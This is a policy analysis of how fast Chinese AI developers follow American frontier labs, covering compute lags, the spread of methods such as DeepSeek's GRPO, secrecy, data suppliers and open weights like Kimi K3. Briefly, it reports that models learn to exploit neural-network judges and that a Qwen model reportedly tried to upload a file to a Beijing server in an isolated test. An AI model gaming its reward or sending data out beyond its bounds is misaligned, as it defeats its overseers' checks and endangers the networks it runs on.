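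Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Capability X and three developers: a large company, a smaller one and an individual. At first none of them can afford to develop it. As efficiency improves, the large company can afford it first, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. By then the large company has newer capabilities that the other two lack. No developer can keep Capability X to itself for long, but the large company can still be the first to reach each new capability.

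Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.5 each year. Under the formula for the lag, a company that spends a hundredth of the leader's original budget, and never raises its spending, could reproduce the capability after roughly three years. By then, a frontier growing 15-fold a year would have about four thousand times as much effective compute as that company. A national competitor that starts with the same hundredfold deficit but increases its compute as fast as the leader would need about 20 months to reproduce the same capability.

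Pilz and colleagues assume at first that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leader's advantage. The largest companies have raised their spending fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. These companies also make many of the algorithmic advances and publish less about them than they used to. The third assumption understates how easily a follower can catch up, since it can use published or stolen weights without paying to train a model.

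### Thresholds and ceilings

The value of a lead of a few months depends on what the leader can do in that time. Pilz and colleagues stress that most capability thresholds are gradual, but capabilities sometimes appear over a short stretch of progress. Their example is language models, which became useful as chatbots only once they could write coherent text. Another example comes from the Chrome tests of July 2026, in which the leading American models could gain full control of a machine and Kimi K3 could not. A lead of a few months is worth much more while such a difference lasts.

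The most important threshold may be the point at which AI models greatly speed up AI research. Suppose the leader reaches it ten months before the follower, and its effective compute then grows 100-fold a year instead of 15-fold. By the time the follower reaches the threshold, its deficit in effective compute has grown from tenfold to about fiftyfold. If the follower then speeds up equally, the lag stays at ten months and the deficit at about fiftyfold. But the follower would probably speed up less and fall further behind, because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers.

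The opposite happens when both countries speed up together. The deficit stays the same and the lag gets shorter. A government that sees the frontier accelerate therefore needs to know whether both countries can use whatever is causing it. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

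Followers can catch up more easily on tasks where performance has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, for example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, which left almost no room for later models to improve. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. The leader may still keep its customers, perhaps by building its model into products that people already use. Small advantages also remain valuable in direct contests such as financial trading, where a slightly faster model can take most of the profit.

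When models are near a capability ceiling, the number of copies a country can run may matter more than the quality of its best model. Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) drew a similar distinction, predicting that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have lagged by at least four months since 2023, so the first prediction did not come true on that measure, but the argument about total compute does not depend on it.

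A continuing lead may offer little protection against dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could use its stronger models to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. But a stronger model may not be able to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Where attack is that much easier than defence, when the follower gains the dangerous capability matters more than how far ahead the leader is by then.

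### Knowing that something is possible

The basic formula assumes that the follower needs as much effective compute as the leader did to reach the same level. The follower may need less, because the leader has already shown that the goal is reachable and roughly which approach works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

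A clear example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, academics came fairly close to reproducing it, although they knew only the outline of its design. Their version used about half as much compute, but it scored 80 on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90. This is therefore better evidence that copying is fast than that it takes less compute. Reasoning models provide some evidence that copying takes less compute too. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

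If the follower can reach a given level with q times less effective compute than the leader needed, the lag becomes ln(k/q) / ln g. With a tenfold deficit (k = 10) and g = 15, a threefold saving cuts the lag from ten months to just over five. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Even a tenfold saving would not bring the lag to zero in practice, because the follower would still have to learn what the leader had done and then train its own model.

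### Why the gap did not widen

In March 2026 Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that he and many other analysts were "bewildered by the way the gap isn't bigger". He put open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and thought it remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets had kept the gap so stable. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he wrote that he had expected closed models to pull away, especially from the second half of 2025, because their developers had more compute for training and research.

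This is less surprising given the formula, in which a constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag, however large the ratio is. The lag should grow only if the ratio does. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the overall compute gap has not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap has not either. Epoch AI has good data only on training runs, where the gap has grown somewhat. But even if the whole compute gap had doubled, the lag would have grown by only two or three months, which is less than the difference between estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2.

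It is also unclear whether the lag is unusually short. At g = 15, Z.ai's elevenfold spending deficit implies a lag of about ten and a half months, whereas CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind. To account for the difference, Z.ai would have had to make up roughly a factor of three through borrowing or better methods of its own, which is well within what Epoch AI thinks distillation can do. At g = 100, the formula gives just over six months, so the spending deficit alone would explain the lag. This is only a rough check because the spending figures are a year older than the model, but it shows that whether the lag seems short depends largely on how fast one thinks the frontier is moving.

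The gap may also have widened where tests cannot detect it. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, argued this in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, pointing to the models American companies have not released. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. The longer lags on private tests support him on the size of the gap but do not show that it is growing.

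Lambert still expects American closed models to draw clearly ahead, mainly because copying is getting harder. A model's answers used to be enough to train an imitator, but agents learn from elaborate practice environments, which developers can hide. Companies with many users can also learn from their users' work, much of it in fields such as law and health care, where little material is on the public web. In terms of the model, both changes would lower β, the rate of borrowing. If β halved, an insight delay of six months would gradually grow to twelve, which would add 2.4 months to the lag with a = 3 and g = 15, or 3.9 months with a = 20 and g = 100. Lambert also expects Chinese open-model developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and thinks the effect on their models would show three to nine months later.

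## Estimating what spreads through papers, preprints and talk

An algorithmic insight can spread as a bare idea or together with the know-how to use it. The idea may fit in a sentence, such as "reward a language model for correct answers and it will learn to reason". The know-how includes what data to use, which settings keep a large training run stable and which variations have already failed. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026. His *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects, describes building a top model as meticulous work on every component. He thinks China has plenty of people who are good at solving problems already shown to be solvable elsewhere. If he is right, Chinese developers can get a lot out of a bare idea because they can work out the know-how themselves.

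### How an insight travels

Nobody has timed the routes systematically, but their rough speed and content are clear enough.

| Route | When outsiders learn | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Often before a product exists | The direction of the work |
| Product launch | On the day | That something is possible, and how well it works |
| Social media and podcasts | Within days of any news | Hints, rumours and which papers matter |
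| Conferences and private conversation | At any time, sometimes before publication | What worked and what failed, if people are willing to talk |
| Preprint or technical report | On publication, perhaps months after the discovery | The method, in as much detail as the authors choose |
| Released code | On publication | A working version, often a small one |
| Shared supplier | When it sells to a second customer | Training tasks and data |

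Technical reports vary widely in detail. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives the learning rate and the number of training steps, while OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out even the size of the model. Code contains more know-how than most reports. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants document every record in full, so anyone can reproduce it, but the contest cannot show which tricks still help in a far larger model.

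Chinese researchers are well placed to pick up informal talk. According to Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), many of those who do the daily work at the leading labs are students in their twenties who are constantly on X and discuss technical subjects in English fairly easily. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that lab technicians were eager to exchange technical knowledge with visiting experts. It also warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression, so what people learn this way is less reliable than a method they can test.

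Job advertisements show a company's plans but not its methods. In March 2026 DeepSeek advertised 17 jobs, several of them for work on AI agents. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of a new direction. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) could tell that ByteDance still ran models on Nvidia chips and that Moonshot wanted its own data centres, but they could not tell how much compute either company had.

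### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It said it had trained them to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that they did better with more training and more time to reason before answering. It did not publish the method, and it showed users a summary of the models' reasoning instead of the full text. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, and described in detail how it had trained the model.

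DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r, for reaching the correct result and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
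3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need many questions that the model gets right only some of the time. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, typically trains a second network to predict how good an answer will be. GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group's average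 instead.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its base model, V3, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The experimental model, called R1-Zero, produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches.

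R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It trained the model further on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

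DeepSeek's R1 report contains much practical know-how as well as the idea. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges. For the same reason, it used judges of helpfulness and safety for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the first version of the report also described two approaches that had failed. Other developers could avoid these mistakes without paying for the experiments. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) called R1's training process the standard reference for reasoning models.

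DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI's launch of o1 that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked and was worth a large investment. It could not have learned its training algorithm, GRPO, that way, because its own researchers had published the method in early 2024, months before the launch. It also could not have copied o1's full reasoning from the public service. It may have used American models in other ways. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had been training on the outputs of American models since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

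DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, so it might have built a reasoning model without o1, though probably later. Lambert stresses in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that DeepSeek changed course faster than many American companies. DeepSeek took four months to produce a first good version, but on SemiAnalysis' tests, open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview. The idea therefore seems to have reached China about twice as fast as the full capability did. The first model to overtake o1 on Epoch AI's index was also American, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025.

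### How much insights are worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

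Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since described a serious weakness in it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The study assumed that insights spread instantly, so that every lab had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Correcting for this could cut the measured growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho's best guess for 2026 is still a tenfold gain each year, because he includes post-training, which the older study left out. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

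*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a still higher estimate. It found that the compute needed to match earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is good if the aim is to measure how fast the best algorithms improve. But a follower does not have to repeat a leader's waste, so the higher estimate may describe some episodes of catching up quite well.

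These estimates differ widely but have similar implications for the value of secrecy. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, the formula for the lag gives 0.3 months of extra lead for each month that secrecy delays insights if algorithms improve twofold a year, 0.6 if they improve tenfold and 0.7 if they improve fiftyfold. Across Ho's whole interval, a month of secrecy adds between one and three weeks of lead.

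### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation treats an insight as equally useful to everyone who has it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped, so using them all together gave a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A follower that adopts improvements from several papers, each offering a modest saving, should expect much less than the product of those savings.

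Compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one fragment at a time, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this growing advantage to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold saving. They attributed another 3.7-fold saving to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain. Total gains were about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 but less than 100-fold for very small models.

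This evidence is only suggestive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues considered this kind of progress in 2024 and found little sign of it in their data. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training.

If the finding holds, publication helps large developers most. Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022, so anyone could use them, but only developers with a lot of compute got the full benefit. The need for compute limits China less than it limits universities and small firms. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek trained R1 with about 300 times as much compute as the 2023 level in the extrapolation, enough to benefit from both ideas.

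China would have difficulty recognizing the next such idea. A method that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a developer short of compute could read about it and reasonably ignore it. News that a leading company is using the method in its largest model might then be more useful than the paper.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the pattern but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing quickly. Researchers who expected to have little compute might have found different ones. Chinese work on attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, may be an example. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says Chinese labs cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude because they could not simply use more chips.

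### What suppliers pass on

Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Papers rarely include the data, but a developer can often buy something similar.

Specialist companies sell expert-written examples and reinforcement-learning environments. An environment consists of a task, a place for the model to attempt it, such as a simulated office program, and a way to score the result. According to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotated data. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a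 year.

American suppliers also serve Chinese developers. Lawfare puts the six largest Chinese labs' spending with them at more than $500 million a year. That figure is rough, since it came from two data entrepreneurs who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. It also covers many services besides environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Lawfare also quotes SemiAnalysis' view that environments from the American company Surge "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

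Researchers in China gave Lambert a somewhat different account, saying that they usually built their own environments because the quality from local suppliers was poor. Both accounts can be true if the largest companies buy heavily and others do not, but the difference between them makes it hard to say how much Chinese developers would lose if Washington banned the sales. Lawfare favours restrictions, and Representative Michael McCaul has said that suppliers should stop working for China if they want US government contracts, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026).

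A supplier can leak information even if it never resells a customer's data, because a lab's orders show what it is trying to teach its models. Tencent, for example, asked American suppliers for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that American labs moved their business away from the supplier Scale to stop Meta from seeing which data they wanted most.

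### Whether secrecy works

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for secrecy in 2024. He argued that American labs were guarding their algorithmic insights far too loosely, even though those insights could be worth as much as a far larger computing cluster. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he puts algorithmic gains at half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a lab with two years of insights that its rivals lack has the equivalent of ten times their compute.

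The argument is sound if the secrets last. With Ho's tenfold yearly gain, keeping insights secret from Chinese developers for an extra year would add seven months to the lead, about as much as the gap CAISI measured in 2026. But OpenAI kept o1's method secret, and a capable imitator still appeared within about four months. According to Epoch AI, rivals learn unpublished methods through gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information. Security measures can reduce gossip and theft, but they cannot hide a successful product from competitors working on the same problem.

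Withholding methods probably works better when copying is expensive. Cottier, who has studied the spread of language models, argues that high training costs and unpublished weights can significantly limit diffusion, and that developers without those protections must rely more on keeping their methods secret. A company could also keep a breakthrough for internal use, so that rivals never see the product. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Some interviewees thought news of such models would still spread through insider leaks and a culture of boasting.

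The known cases also make secrecy look less effective than it is. Outsiders learn of a secret only when someone rediscovers or reveals it, so a method that one company has kept to itself for three years is missing from the public record. Four months is therefore a reasonable guess for an idea that a product launch reveals, but it may be far too short for improvements in data or training that users never notice.

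American companies benefit from Chinese openness. They can read DeepSeek's full papers on GRPO and R1, while DeepSeek has no comparable account of OpenAI's o1. Nobody outside the American companies can say how much of their progress comes from Chinese papers. If Chinese developers responded to American secrecy by no longer publishing, American companies would lose a free source of ideas.

### What secrecy costs

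Secrecy between American companies makes them repeat one another's failed experiments and gives each a stronger reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities. Any lab's research would then move every lab forward together, so none could get ahead by doing more of it, and each would take full account of the danger it was creating. In a version with three labs, full publication cut capabilities research to about a fifth of its level when the model removed only the contest to be first.

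The result holds only if labs publish everything, because any private research gives them a reason to speed up again. A government that wanted both less racing at home and a longer lead over China would need American labs to share their findings with each other but keep them from foreign competitors, even though many more people would know each secret.

Outside researchers also need information to check whether models are safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, so that developers can share the evidence for a safety claim without explaining how to build the model. This should work for many test results, but some findings that matter for safety also help people build models. For example, DeepSeek's observation that models learn to exploit neural networks that judge their outputs is a warning for safety researchers, but it is also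 useful to anyone training a reasoning model.

A government could go further and review research before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this as a way to enforce limits on dangerous research and cites two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. Reviewing AI papers would be harder, because researchers cannot reliably predict how a new method will affect a model's capabilities. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable papers may report only a small improvement in a small model.

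## Estimating what open weights give away

Anyone who downloads published weights can use the trained model the same day, whereas someone who reads a paper on a training method still has to do the training. But a country that downloads the weights still lacks much of what the developer used to make the model, so it has only part of what it needs to build frontier models of its own.

### What came with Kimi K3

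Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's model card, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Lü Qian (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot also released a technical report and three pieces of its training software, including one that runs the environments in which agents practise.

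Anyone with the hardware can now run K3, and Moonshot can't monitor their use or cut them off. They can also use its answers to train other models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published Llama and Qwen models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, K3's weights also pass on some of Claude's abilities to everyone who downloads them.

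Weights are harder to study than ordinary software. Kuaidao Qingyi (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, notes that programmers can read source code line by line but see only enormous tables of numbers in a file of weights. The design of the network is easier to learn from. Moonshot estimates that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as that of its predecessor, K2. Under the formula for the lag, a 2.5-fold gain equals four months of frontier progress at g = 15. American companies would gain that much only if their own methods were no better than K2's, which is unlikely.

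Other Chinese developers probably learn more. K3 uses a version of multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024, in 24 of its 93 layers. Chinese companies can therefore build on their competitors' work, while the three leading American developers keep their best designs from each other.

Moonshot described how it collected K3's training data but did not release the data itself, so nobody can reproduce the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. Withholding the data is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe. Without the data, outsiders cannot check what a model learned from, or remove harmful material and retrain the model.

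### What more training got out of the same model

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a recipient of K3's weights could still be missing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. The two models are the same size. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares their results on independent tests:

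| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks at a computer's command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23% | 25% |

The extra training barely changed the model's ability in physics but made it far better at carrying out long tasks. Everyone who downloaded K3 in July had the base model that Moonshot improved, but they lacked Moonshot's collection of practice environments and may have lacked the compute to use one. Software was less of an obstacle. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools, developed with Moonshot and Nvidia, for running K3 and training it further by reinforcement learning.

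A model's release-day score can therefore understate what its weights give away. A recipient with good environments and plenty of chips might have got from K3 to something like K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's help, while others had to wait for the next download on 4 November.

Post-training also cannot produce the next base model. K3 has a different architecture from K2, so Moonshot had to pretrain it from scratch, and a country that wanted its own successor to K3 would have to do the same.

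### The cost of running a free model

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each piece of text, so less than 4% of its weights are active at once. This saves computation but not memory. The chips must hold all the experts because the next piece of text may need different ones.

The Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (2026) worked out the hardware needed to deploy several Chinese models in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*. The dollar figures below use the article's exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

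| Model | Weights | Nvidia chips | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 H200s | $260,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 H200s | $530,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 B200s | $3.6 million |

The K3 figure covers only the chips, not electricity, cooling or staff. Kuaidao Qingyi estimates a lower price for 64 chips, about $2.4 million. Moonshot recommends at least that many, probably for serving many users quickly, since 64 B200s have roughly eight times the memory the weights take up. Moonshot's model card also lists a Dell server with eight newer Nvidia chips, which have just enough memory for the model. American chips are not essential either, since Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own Ascend systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

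These sums are trivial for a government, though far more than a household could afford. Even the highest is around a hundredth of the cost of building a leading system from scratch.

Even with free weights, serving a whole population takes a lot of compute. Thompson (2026) explains in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that free weights save a company the cost of research, which is the same however many customers it has, but not the cost of computing each answer, which grows with use. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, the model attracted so many customers that the company had to stop accepting new subscriptions for lack of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

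### Which way the weights flow

When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, open weights were spreading from the United States to other countries. Every model in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases was American or French until DeepSeek V2 in May 2024. The early American weights helped developers elsewhere get started but didn't bring them near the frontier. On SemiAnalysis' composite of four tests, Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By July 2024, American open weights gave away much more. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best proprietary model when Meta published it, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Chinese developers could download it like anyone else.

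Since then the flow has mostly reversed. Lambert lists ten key releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, but it scored 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. A Chinese developer that already has Kimi might learn something from Ergo's design but gains little capability from the weights.

Meanwhile, American companies rely on the Chinese models. Zhang Fengjing (2026) reports in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that six platforms outside China, including the American firms Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, supported K3 on the day its weights came out. By early October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers.

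So open weights now do little to shorten America's lead over China, but much more to shorten its lead over everyone else. By Raschka's measure, a country with no AI developer of its own but with the chips to run the model was 64 days behind the public frontier on the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. It could not have made the model itself, though, and its position depends on the next release. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and nobody replaced them, a country that only downloads models would fall about a month further behind every month.

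### Why a follower publishes, and why it might stop

Moonshot's stated aims for K3 were to speed up the use of advanced AI and promote research on general AI, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot also had good commercial reasons to release the weights. If others run its model in their data centres, a company short of chips can reach customers it could not serve itself. Foreign customers who would not send their documents to a Chinese company can run the model on their own machines. Outside engineers write software for it, and a strong free model attracts attention a start-up could not afford to buy.

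Publishing a model can also hurt rivals, because a free model limits what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for models that are only slightly better. Lambert notes that large companies also have an interest in making whatever complements their own product cheap. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and customers need more of it if good models cost nothing.

Publishing a model's weights costs a developer least when it is well behind, because few customers would pay much for its model anyway. It gives up more revenue as it gets closer to the frontier. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of text) for K3's output, but by October the cheapest independent host, which hadn't paid for any of the research, charged $9. Moonshot charges $10 for K3.1 Pro.

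Moonshot has also tightened its terms. Willison reports that K2's licence only required very large users to display the model's name. According to Lambert, K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not count such licences as open source.

Alibaba went further on 16 November 2026, when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. PyTorchKR (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, points out that Alibaba had published the weights of a Max model only once, in August, and still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. The launch was therefore less of a break with earlier flagships than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

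Alibaba's announcement did not mention publishing the Max weights, so we can only infer its motives. The new design cut the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test from $4.43 to $1.67, an advantage the company may want to keep from competitors. Alibaba can also sell the model through its own cloud business, which Moonshot lacks. Interconnects argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and Alibaba's decision fits that view. But one closed flagship does not yet establish a trend, since Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier and Meta has returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open.

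### A release that nobody can recall

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, block the people misusing it or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. If Moonshot deleted K3 from its own page, the 26 hosts and an unknown number of other people would still have it. A licence might restrain a company that worries about being sued, but it wouldn't restrain a criminal.

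Many recipients prefer open weights partly because nobody can take back a model once they have downloaded it. A ministry that builds its services on Claude or GPT, by contrast, depends on an American company and on American export policy.

Because a developer can delay publishing a model's weights but can't take them back afterward, a short wait has some value even if the release will probably do more good than harm. If the model is first available only through the developer's own service, outside testers can look for problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. Moonshot waited 11 days after launch to publish K3's weights and 12 days for K3.1 Pro's. That is enough time to run standard tests, but probably not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

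### Restricting Chinese open models

Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On 24 July, 25 organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Four days later the letter had 133 signatories by Zhang's count, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The companies' interests are relevant to the letter, since Nvidia and the cloud companies profit whenever somebody runs an open model, while Anthropic sells only closed ones.

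A ban on Chinese weights would do little to preserve the American lead. It would deprive Moonshot of some licence fees and send some American customers back to American models, but it would not remove copies abroad or slow training in China. American start-ups would lose access to cheap models that their foreign competitors could still use. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under another name.

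The case for restrictions is stronger where security matters more than price. Stan reports that in October the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and one incident doesn't show intent. But since nobody can tell what a model is meant to do by inspecting its weights, a government has good reason to keep models it cannot vouch for out of defence networks and power grids. It can do that through its own purchasing rules, without restricting other users.

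### Funding American alternatives

Thompson would rather see the United States enable its own open models. This would give American companies and allied governments an alternative to Chinese weights and win back some of the influence a country gains when others build on its technology. It would not reduce diffusion, since it adds another source of free models.

How much such a policy gave away to China would depend on how capable the models were. An American release at the frontier would give Chinese developers several months of progress, but one no better than the best Chinese open model would give them very little, and Ergo meets that condition. The government could therefore support open models up to the level of the best Chinese ones. That limit would rise as Chinese companies released better models and stop rising if China closed its models. The drawback is that American open models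 would never be the best available, so customers who want the strongest free model would still choose a Chinese one.

### Preparing for what will spread

Defenders have to prepare for open models under either policy, because the copies already exist. Closed frontier models give them some months of warning about what open models will be able to do. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which Epoch AI reported in October, depended on the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Browser makers can shorten that delay without controlling anyone's weights.

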